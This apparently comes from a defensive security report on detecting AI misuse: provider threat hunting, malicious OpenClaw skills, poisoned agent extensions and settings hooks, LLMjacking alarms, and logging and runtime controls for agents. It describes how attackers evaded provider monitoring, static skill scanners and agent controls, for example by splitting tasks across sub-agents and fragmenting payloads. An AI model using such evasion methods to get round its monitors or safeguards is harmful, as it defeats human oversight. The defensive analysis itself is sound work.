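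A provider can sometimes act before an account has sent a prompt. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts using network addresses and domains that had already appeared in intelligence from Google and the security company Silent Push. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two. Email, payment and connection details can also help identify fake accounts. One pool of nearly 5,000 that Anthropic found in 2026 used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that send traffic through home connections. Each of these is weak evidence on its own, since many honest customers, for example, pay with virtual cards.

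Classifiers can score prompts and the model's outputs for signs of forbidden work. After it found GTG-2002, Anthropic began building a classifier for his kind of activity, which means it had found him without one. Its analysts found him by hunting, or searching without an alert to start from. They also found a Chinese attacker this way. His campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases lasted nine months. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer using Clio, a tool that analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. Samples of his malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

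Analysts also look for links between accounts, and between accounts and attacks that others have seen. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts after finding, among other things, that the email address behind one of them had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another case, in which the company's indicators overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Analysts can use such a link to find everything else that shares it, and ban the accounts as a group.

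Reading whole sessions can be the most revealing method, because attackers have models do their paperwork. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts in a covert influence campaign had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how the operators tried to avoid exposure. These reports are not always honest. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* recounts how Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents that they could take credit for. (It is some comfort that intelligence officers also pad their reports.)

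### Why single requests look harmless

Suppose a provider reviews four requests one at a time: to list the services running on a server, check whether a password opens a database, explain what the database's tables contain, and export one of the tables. A system administrator might send any of these during ordinary work. They amount to an intrusion only when they are taken together and the owner has not given permission.

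GTG-1002's framework exploited this by giving each sub-agent a task that looked legitimate in isolation, so the instance doing the work had no information about the purpose either. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) points out that the campaign was observable only in aggregate, although the requests were visible all along. A Russian-speaking group had done something similar by hand with ChatGPT. It developed malware through small improvements, using temporary email accounts for one-off sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*.

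A better filter for single messages won't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the message. Grouping puts some of it back:

- Grouping by account restores the order of events, from scanning through breaking in to taking data.
- Grouping by target shows that one customer is probing thirty unrelated organisations, or that six apparently unrelated customers are all working on the same one.
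- Grouping by time shows the pace and persistence of the work. At its peak, GTG-1002 made several requests a second, which nobody can type.

An attacker can counter each of these by opening new accounts, spreading targets among them or slowing down, though an attacker who does all three loses much of the advantage of using an agent. Grouping also does little to distinguish a spy from a professional penetration tester, who performs the same steps with the same tools under contract. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know who its customer is. Since 2026 Anthropic has sent riskier work of this kind through a verification programme for defenders. Grouping is also limited to the data the provider keeps. Some customers have agreements under which it retains no prompts or outputs, and Anthropic has found at least one platform using a service of this kind to hide its content.

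### What the provider and the victim each see

| | Model provider | Victim's security team |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and cover story | Sees them, but they may be lies | Cannot see them |
| The attack itself | Sees the commands the model writes and the results it reads, including stolen data | Sees scans, sign-ins and database queries, if it logs them |
| Who is behind it | Sees an account, a payment method and an address, any of which may be false or stolen | Sees the address of the attacking machine, and usually nothing that shows whether a model is involved |
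| Success and damage | Sees what passes through the model, including successes the model invented | Can check its own systems |
| Other victims | Sees every target that the attacker works on through this provider | Usually sees only itself |
| Work done with another provider's model | Cannot see it | Sees only the effects |

Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from the provider. The victims could have supplied much of the missing evidence, and their silence contributed to the dispute that followed.

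### The dispute over GTG-1002

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators, that the tools were ordinary and that nobody outside the company could check the automation figure. AI CERTs also mentions researchers who urged caution because there was little independent validation.

Critics are right that the November report contains no network address, domain or file hash from the campaign. Anthropic had published such indicators in its August report, which gave the web and email addresses of a man selling ransomware. Anthropic responds that it shared information directly with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. That may well have helped the victims it knew about, but not an organisation that the same group had attacked by other means. Indicators age quickly, as Bianco argued, so a list published in November might have blocked very little, but companies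 could still have used it to search their September logs. A match would have been the first outside confirmation of the campaign.

The objection about tools repeats Anthropic's own statement that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for testing security. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later study of accounts it had banned, found that the group used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, a range comparable to that of dozens of accounts the company rated as medium risk. Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks, which sells automated defences, both reply that the new part was an agent chaining the tools together. This is mostly good news for a SOC, because rules that catch scanning, reused credentials and bulk database queries should still work. However, the SOC has less time to act on the alerts.

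The automation figure is the weakest part of the report. Anthropic bases it on tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but doesn't explain how it got from these to a percentage. Several requests a second prove that software was sending them, but an ordinary script can work that fast, so speed alone doesn't show who made the decisions. It's also unclear what total the percentage refers to. Anthropic gives Claude's share as a portion of "tactical work" and the human share as 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In its two worked examples, people account for about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time. Their share of the important decisions would be far higher, since they chose the targets, authorised the break-ins and approved what to steal. The figure is best read as an interested party's estimate that the agent did most of the labour.

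Later sources add less independent evidence than they seem to. Guru and colleagues supply new details, including that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but they work for Anthropic and used its records. Palo Alto Networks notes that the AI Incident Database tracks the case independently, but a database entry does not by itself corroborate Anthropic's records.

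The outside evidence that attacks of this kind happen is better. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting offensive agents, cite researchers who in February 2026 discovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attacker had combined Claude with OpenAI's models. In July 2026 Microsoft described an operation called CaptiveCrunch, which targeted guests on hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later matched its method of theft and malware delivery to a group that Anthropic had itself been watching. This makes Anthropic's investigators more credible in general, but it can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

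### Provider detection in 2026

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. Four fifths of the actors had misused Claude Code. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69 per cent developed tools or malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement (going from one system to another inside a victim's network), but they had the highest average risk of any group.

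The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The risk score is also Anthropic's own. One of the score's three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so an account that has Claude do more of the attack will tend to score higher.

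The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk (a correlation of 0.27), and ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that runs the stages of an attack one after another by itself. Anthropic is therefore developing detection signals for long autonomous runs, for changes of direction made by the model and for attacks that use tools through MCP. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, instead of only banning the account afterwards.

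Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It says that GTG-1002's way of working (the report writes GTG-10002) had spread to every class of attacker the team investigated, including lone individuals. One breach went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. This time Anthropic published indicators for several of the cases, including domains and the addresses that attackers had connected from. The National (2026) quotes an X user who still complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

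In one of the new cases, a group called GTG-20006, whose activity fits that of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until none did. File hashes were never very useful indicators, and they are even less useful against such an attacker because they go out of date so quickly. But the group still broke in by familiar means, such as tricking people into approving a sign-in from the attacker's device. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. So far, then, the attacker behaviours at the top of Bianco's pyramid have remained more useful for detection than the file hashes at the bottom.

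OpenAI's public reports for 2026 are less informative about intrusions. The case studies in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mostly about scams and covert influence, and its June report is about two influence campaigns. Much of OpenAI's later published work concerns distillation, in which somebody collects a model's outputs in bulk to train another model. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week by November. Anthropic fights distillation by tracing groups of accounts to one organisation and requiring suspicious customers to prove their identity, and both methods should also help against intruders.

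### Where the provider's view ends

A ban does little to slow a determined attacker. After Anthropic removed a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude for dangerous biology, the operator returned within days. He also changed the platform to send sensitive requests to a more permissive model, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic would then have seen fewer alarming prompts even though the work had not stopped.

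Attackers often use several models. OpenAI had noticed this by October 2025, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that they may use different models at different points in an operation. If one company's model scans the network and another's sorts the stolen data, each provider can group activity by account, target and time and still see only its own part of the campaign. The providers have to share what they see to put the parts together. Stolen API keys make an attacker's activity look like an innocent customer's, and one hacktivist used them to run a campaign for a month.

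None of these detection methods works once an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines. Anyone can download such a model's files, and an attacker can also alter the model to remove its refusals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are even more concerned about sophisticated attacks of this kind than about attacks with rented models. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may make this worse. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities this way, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copies. Some of those developers release their models' weights.

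This also limits what anyone can learn from providers' statistics. If the number of banned accounts falls, attackers may have given up or moved to models that nobody monitors. Victims' logs and honeypots contain the evidence that could distinguish these explanations.

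## 2026: malicious add-ons, altered settings and stolen model access

In 2025, attackers mostly hijacked agents by getting hostile text in front of a model. Tool poisoning and the postmark-mcp package showed that they could also use the add-ons people install around an agent, and in 2026 many attackers did. They published malicious skills, tampered with a coding extension, edited settings files and stole the keys companies use to access paid models. Most of these attacks involve ordinary malware or a stolen password, which gives a SOC more to find than hidden text alone.

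### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot at Anthropic's request and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Users give it orders through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read their mail, run commands and control a browser. It quickly became popular, and many people set it up carelessly. Addington (2026) writes in *The AI SOC’s Hardest Year* that within weeks researchers had documented more than 30,000 instances exposed on the public internet, but does not say who counted them or how. Such counts usually come from scanning for machines that answer in a recognisable way. Some of those machines may still require a password, so the number an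 intruder could have entered may be much smaller.

Users extend OpenClaw with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, which at first did not review them for security. Koi, the company that found postmark-mcp, audited the 2,857 skills then available with help from an OpenClaw bot and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used the same trick to install the same malware. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

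In a separate count, the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills that all used one control server. VirusTotal found more than 300 from a single account, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender found 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks to be malicious. These counts overlap and can't be added together, because the account that VirusTotal singled out is also the most popular publisher on McCarty's list.

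None of them is a count of victims either. That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but download figures are easy to fake. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly had inflated the figure for his backdoored demonstration skill, and many users then downloaded it.

A skill from the large campaign, which might have a name like youtube-summarize-pro, works like this:

1. A user finds the skill on ClawHub and installs it. The files often look clean, and no malware runs yet.
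2. In the instructions, the publisher has added a section on "prerequisites", claiming that the skill needs another program first. The trigger is somebody acting on this. Either the user runs the command, or the agent reads the same instructions and runs it for them.
3. The command fetches a script from outside the marketplace, and the script installs Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. McCarty lists browser passwords, the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets and credentials for remote machines among the things that such skills steal.
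4. The attacker has no need to stay on the machine, because the stolen passwords and keys work until somebody changes them. Deleting the skill doesn't help with that. The publishers of a few other skills did want lasting access and hid a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which an attacker can type commands.

Unit 42 points out that a skill gets the agent's full authority, including access to sessions where the agent is already signed in. Sign-in records may therefore look as normal as they did at the garden-tool company. But step 3 is conventional malware, which EDR is good at detecting. EDR would record the download, the new program and the program's access to the browser's stored passwords. Blocking the one server address that McCarty identified would also have disrupted all 386 skills until the attackers moved to another. These measures protect only the machines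 a company monitors, though, and an employee trying out OpenClaw may well use a private one.

### Why a scan misses a payload that waits

McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times, and Steinberger replied that he had too much to do. Steinberger then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill when it is published and again each day. ClawHub now approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks those the scan finds malicious. Steinberger called this "one layer" of defence.

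A static scan examines a skill's files without running them. It can't detect a program that the skill will download later, and it can miss one that is already there. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a test skill named report-brief-sync, which is documented as a tool for tidying report notes. A helper script in the skill checks the notes for words such as "continuity" or "archive". If it finds one, it joins several text fragments into the path of the file that holds the agent's login details, joins others into a server address, and prepares to send the file there. A scanner that searches for the full path or address won't find it, because the skill's files contain both only in fragments. Running the skill once in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, may also miss the attack if the test notes contain no trigger word.

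Lan and Xiao's method tries to fit its tests to each skill. A language model first reads the skill and lists the tools and data it could touch, then writes plausible user requests that would exercise the risky parts. The software prepares a sandbox containing whatever the skill might target, such as files, mock credentials or saved memory, and has an OpenClaw agent carry out the requests with only that skill enabled. Another model call judges the trace. If the trace reveals a harmful branch, the skill counts as malicious even when the agent refused to follow that branch.

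They tried this on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills and compared it with six static scanners, four of which appear here:

| Method | Malicious skills caught (of 50) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | 44 | 4 |
| SkillScanner | 35 | 6 |
| SkillScanner with a language model as judge | 49 | 45 |
| Aguara | 32 | 7 |
| Semgrep with custom rules | 17 | 0 |

The new method is clearly more accurate than SkillScanner. The paper reports 90% accuracy against 77%, a lead of 13 percentage points. But the rates in the same table imply 79% for SkillScanner, so either the lead is 11 points or one of the rates is wrong.

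Whether 4 false alarms in 50 is acceptable depends on how many skills are malicious. Half of the test set was malicious, but on ClawHub in mid-February about 824 of 10,700 skills were. If the method did equally well there, it would catch about 725 malicious skills, miss about 100 and flag about 790 harmless ones, so just under half of the skills it flagged would be malicious. That is workable if a person reviews each flag, but not accurate enough for blocking skills automatically.

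Lan and Xiao also had an attacker rewrite 20 malicious skills over several rounds. SkillScanner and Aguara both went from catching all 20 to catching none, SkillScanner after one round and Aguara after two, while the runtime method still caught 19 or 20. The comparison favors the runtime method, because in each round the attacker kept the variant that best evaded the static scanners and did not try to evade the runtime method. An attacker who did try might have the skill look for signs of a sandbox first, or wait a month. The worked example is also a slightly odd illustration of the benefits of running skills, because the agent reached its verdict on report-brief-sync by reading the helper script, which it found suspicious and refused to execute.

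Lan and Xiao acknowledge that some of the malicious skills were generated for the test, that they tried only one platform, and that a skill that passes may still contain an untested trigger. For companies, the method makes most sense as a second check on skills that have passed a lightweight static scan and would get access to something valuable.

### Add-ons that change after people trust them

A test before installation covers only the version tested. In August 2026 Zenity's researchers described attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though the same caveat about download counts applies. The company therefore has to repeat its checks with every update, or hold updates back until it has checked them.

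A well-known name on an add-on is limited protection. On 29 October 2026, a tampered build of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of Cursor, which gets its extensions from the open marketplace Open VSX. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) relays an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for signing in to the machine and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server, retrying about every 60 seconds if the connection failed. It also created a start-up file with an Apple-style name on Macs and a scheduled task called SysMon on Windows to survive a restart.

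Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. On many Macs the attacker couldn't use the new key, because a faulty check in the code skipped the step that turns on remote sign-in. EDR could still record the malware's change to the key list, its new start-up item and its regular outgoing connection, which continued after the editor had closed. The malware also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. Phorion thinks the attacker wanted these names to decide which machines to target first.

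### A settings file that fetches a backdoor

An intruder already inside a company can compromise an AI agent by changing its settings, without using a marketplace. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, and Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* recounts the attack. The group posed as recruiters, using AI-generated photographs, and approached people at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. It sent them to fake meeting sites and persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script. Once inside, the attackers changed files named `.claude/settings.json` in the company's code repositories so that starting Claude Code downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

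Claude Code reads this file when it starts in a project. Teams often keep it in the repository so that all developers have the same settings, so one changed file can reach everyone on the project. The file can include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE probably used one. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* lists five npm packages, discovered in May 2026, that abused hooks. Falcon Internet, a second-hand source, writes that in June attackers planted start-up hooks for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI in 73 Microsoft repositories.

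As with postmark-mcp, the model is not involved. The command runs without a tool call, so the trace may show nothing suspicious. The defender has to examine the file, the programs that Claude Code starts and what the intruder does next.

The file is the easiest of these to check. Comparing hashes works here, as it does for tool descriptions, but it also flags every harmless edit. A narrower rule would look for edits that add a command, a download address or a new tool server. SRA's *TIGR Threat Watch* recommends reviewing these files as strictly as program code, which could catch the change before it reaches anyone's laptop. The same rule should cover other agents' files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), of VirusTotal and Google, list agent instructions, runtime settings and extension packages among the things that can influence what a coding agent trusts and executes.

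If the changed file gets through, EDR can record the child processes, meaning the programs that Claude Code starts. A coding agent starts command shells and compilers all day, so a rule against shells is useless. But the agent has little reason to download and run a new program in the first seconds, before the developer has typed anything. If the company also keeps traces, it can look for child processes that match no tool call. Legitimate hooks will match none either, so the team needs a list of the ones it has approved. (How well endpoint software records agents in general is a larger question.)

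MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE also created GitHub access tokens, which let a program act through a user's account, and named them after Microsoft Copilot. A token can be given any name, so the name isn't evidence of who uses it. A team should find out how its own copy of Copilot signs in. If Copilot doesn't use such tokens there, any token named after it should trigger an alert. If it does, the analyst can check who created the token, from which machine, and whether that person had just started an unfamiliar program. A rule that covers all token creation should also work if the attackers choose a different name. In another intrusion, a different group disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for optimising bills.

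### Stolen access to models

Credentials are valuable to intruders partly because they can sell the access the credentials provide. In LLMjacking, they sell a company's access to language models, and the company gets the bill. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* notes that the security company Sysdig says it coined the word in May 2024. Sysdig's first report estimated possible costs of up to $46,000 a day.

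By 2026, different groups specialised in different parts of the trade in stolen AI access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose operators resold the access. Amazon's decoys have also recorded a campaign that used stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises findings by Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant that some groups break in, while others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use.

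Attackers find some of the keys in public code and take others from stolen cloud accounts. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* adds that data-stealing malware now targets the local settings files of AI tools, which often hold keys in plain text. A developer who installs a malicious skill could be paying for strangers' chatbot use within a day.

Google reports charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. One botnet, a network of hijacked machines, made millions of model calls in about 24 hours. A Jet Night supplier made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam) describes the fastest burst, a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. These figures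 come from companies that sell protection and chose striking cases, but they are still useful for setting alarm thresholds.

### A simple alarm for spending and call rate

Suppose the garden-tool company spends $40 on models on a normal day, and spent $8 in its busiest hour of the past month. A thief who runs up $100,000 in a day spends about $4,200 an hour, or $70 a minute. An hourly alarm set at $24, three times the busiest hour's spending, would go off after about 20 seconds of theft. The company doesn't need a limit that tight. An alarm set at $800, a hundred times the busiest hour's spending, would still go off within 12 minutes, and the company's own work would hardly ever trigger it.

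The company should calculate this figure itself, from the number of tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) and the price of each model. If it relied on billing data that arrived eight hours late, it could lose the whole million in a case like Jet Night's. Counting calls is simpler. The Jet Night supplier averaged more than 1,000 calls a minute, two million calls in a day would average about 1,400 a minute, and CrowdStrike's attacker reached almost 100,000 a minute. If the company never makes more than 20 calls a minute, an alarm set at 200 would catch all three.

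A bigger customer could miss a theft if it monitors only its total spending. If it spends $3,000 in its busiest hour and sets an alarm at three times that, a theft of $4,200 in the same hour would bring the total to $7,200, below the $9,000 threshold. It therefore needs a separate threshold for each key or project. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one attacker got round rate limits by continuously creating and deleting short-lived accounts. This would also keep each account below its own threshold, so the company should keep the alarm on total spending as well and treat a burst of new service accounts as an alert in itself.

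False alarms will come from product launches, load tests, overnight jobs that process a year's documents, and software that retries failed calls too often. An agent stuck in a loop will also set off the alarm, but someone needs to stop that anyway. An analyst can usually identify false alarms by checking which key made the calls and from where, and asking the key's owner. Resold access has many unrelated users, so the calls may also suddenly involve a mixture of models and subjects.

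It is harder to know what normal use is. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* that this is a particularly good time for intruders because companies are only starting to work out how much AI they will use, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Last month's baseline may be far too low for an honest team that has just given everyone a coding agent. If the company keeps raising the alert threshold to stop complaints, a patient thief can use more without setting off an alert.

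Neither alarm catches small amounts of use. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes how some attackers first test a key with a request that allows an answer of only one token. A rule for keys used from a new address would catch some of these tests, but it would also flag every employee who travels. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who keeps usage low may never stand out. She suggests price and activity limits, which cap the loss even if nobody reads the alert. However, a thief who uses up the limit also cuts off the company's own agents.

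For parts of a company that don't use AI, the alert threshold can be zero. In several of Mandiant's cases, attackers used stolen keys to switch on AI services that had been off, and Mandiant advises watching for such changes first. An alert on this change comes before the first expensive call, and false alarms usually come from colleagues who started a project without telling anyone.

If one of these alarms is real, revoking the key stops the charges but may not remove the intruder. In one intrusion that Help Net Security describes, the attacker had also searched the victim's data warehouse for administrator passwords and carried out storage operations that investigators linked to data theft. The analyst should look for new accounts, other keys and copied data, and find out how the first key got out.

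## 2026: recording what agents do

An analyst needs records from the time of an incident to find out how a key leaked or who changed a bank account number. Ordinary security logs show what each account did, and investigators usually assume that the account's owner decided to do it. That assumption fails for a hijacked agent, which uses valid credentials and permitted tools.

An agent may also act through somebody else's account. Suppose the clerk at the garden-tool company had connected the agent to her own mailbox and finance login instead of requesting an account for it. The finance system would record that she changed the supplier's bank details at 7:02, when she was still on the train. The investigators would probably suspect her, or a thief with her password, before they thought of the agent. A dishonest clerk could also make the change herself and blame the agent, and the log wouldn't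 show which of them had done it.

### Official advice on identity and monitoring

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this in interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Each agent should have a distinct identity and only the credentials its task requires. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, explains that agents can otherwise disappear into human or service accounts, and that a separate identity lets a team monitor the agent's behaviour independently. (She works for Darktrace, which sells monitoring of this kind.)

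The NCSC also wants companies to treat agent activity much like user activity, within normal security operations and incident response. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the records the NCSC asks for: the agent's transcripts and traces, plus access logs, proxy activity and network traffic from the environment where it runs. Staff should be able to analyse these records both in near real time and afterwards, and, where possible, nobody should be able to alter them. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are there to notice a problem.

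The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents easy for outsiders to trace back to them, for example by using network addresses that outsiders can look up and by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A company that finds an unknown agent in its logs could then call the operator. Criminals won't identify their agents this way, but developers whose agents stray into other companies' systems might.

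On 1 May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance with partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency. The guidance is more detailed about identity, and recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a registry of approved agents. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any not listed. It should also log changes to identities and privileges, and hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. For access control more generally, the agencies refer readers to existing frameworks, such as the Zero Trust Architecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a system verifies each request instead of trusting everything inside the network.

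On 24 November the NCSC added advice about attackers' own agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that this advice also calls for comprehensive logging, so that teams learn to recognise attacks by these agents.

All this advice favours recording a lot. The joint guidance recommends monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, but it doesn't specify a record format or a retention period. A security team still has to decide where to record and what to keep.

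### Five places to record a run

The agent software can record the most, because the instruction, the model's output, each tool call and each result all pass through it. Much of this software can export its records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running programs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens, so a SIEM can read records from different makers' agents in the same way. Recording the text of prompts and results is optional, so a company can follow the conventions and still have no copy of the passage that hijacked its agent.

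AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, is a Python package built on OpenTelemetry that records operational, cognitive and contextual entries. It wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces one entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It also searches the model's output for marked passages of reasoning and stores them separately. For contextual entries, it uses OpenTelemetry to modify common web request and database libraries while the agent runs, so that they log their activity.

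A team that copies this design should examine two of its choices. First, the operational entries summarize arguments and results, with details such as the number of arguments, so they could record the bank fraud as a successful call with three arguments. Second, a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for a business, but it lets the agent keep working unrecorded, so the SOC should raise an alert when a running agent stops sending records.

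A gateway is a server that sits between the agent and its tools. It records the name and arguments of each call that passes through it, can block calls, and keeps its log outside the agent's reach. But it misses calls that take another route, and it doesn't have the whole conversation. If the garden-tool company had put a gateway in front of only its finance system, the gateway would have recorded the new account number but not the email it came from.

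The operating-system kernel is harder to avoid, because programs need it to open files, start other programs or use the network. On Linux, a technology called eBPF lets administrators attach small programs to the kernel that record these operations, even when the agent software reports nothing. However, these sensors record file paths and network addresses but not the contents of files or network traffic. They also don't show which tool call an operation belongs to, and they record every unrelated program on the machine. In the bank fraud, they would have shown a connection to the finance system, just as they would have on any other morning.

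AgentSight, a monitoring tool from 2025, is designed to supply the missing meaning. It uses eBPF to capture both the traffic between an agent and its model and the kernel events, then matches the two. AlSayyad and colleagues object that such tools reveal little about how the agent's reasoning is linked to what the system does. That limitation may be acceptable to a security team, since written reasoning is weak evidence anyway, and a prompt paired with the command that followed it is already far more than most EDR products have recorded.

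The identity provider is the best place to notice that an agent's account has signed in from an unfamiliar machine or gained a new permission. But it records little between sign-ins, and a thief with a stolen API key may never need to sign in. The agencies also warn about agents that share a key, because the log then can't show which agent acted.

The model provider receives the conversation, including the model's requests for tool calls and whatever the agent software reports back. It can't check those reports, and in the postmark-mcp case it would have seen no sign of the blind copy. The provider is the only one of the five that the customer doesn't control, so a team should find out before an incident which of the provider's records it can get and how quickly.

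None of these replaces the log of the system that the agent changes, such as the mail server or the finance system.

### Which actions each control can check

These blind spots had mostly been inferred by reasoning until *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tested some of them. The paper studied runtime controls, which are software that checks an agent's actions as they happen. A control can't check or log an action that never reaches it. The paper listed 15 paths by which an agent can act and identified which of them a control could check from each position. The gateway column below assumes the strictest of the paper's three gateway designs, which sends local tool servers through the gateway and blocks direct network connections.

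| How the agent acts | Gateway | Agent software | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a tool in its own memory, with no outside effect | No | Yes | No |
| Handles files or connections directly from its own process | No | No | Yes |
| Starts another program and waits for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a program running in the background | No | No | Yes |
| Connects to the network without a tool server | Blocked, not checked | No | Yes |
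| Works through a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Calls a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls a local tool server through a pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls a local tool server through another local channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs a tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegates to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Hands a job to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | Depends |
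| Acts on the model's text without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Asks a tool server for something other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Answers a request that a tool server sends back | No | No | Yes |

They then ran tests in eight designs: one with no control, three with a gateway, three with controls in the agent software (one of which also had a gateway), and one with a control in the kernel. The test agent replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model, so every run was the same. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. Together, the actions covered only four of the 15 paths. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, recorded what really happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's log. Before each run, they checked that the control refused a forbidden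 action, because a control that had started but wasn't yet working would have looked like one with a blind spot.

The simplest gateway design checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP. Most of the tests used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway, and a second product, agentgateway, was tested only in the simplest design. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. The permission system and policy engine of Pi, one of the two agent programs tested, also checked all the tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked, except when blocking direct network access stopped two of them. ActPlane, the kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions and killed one of them, but it missed all seven tool calls and one network message.

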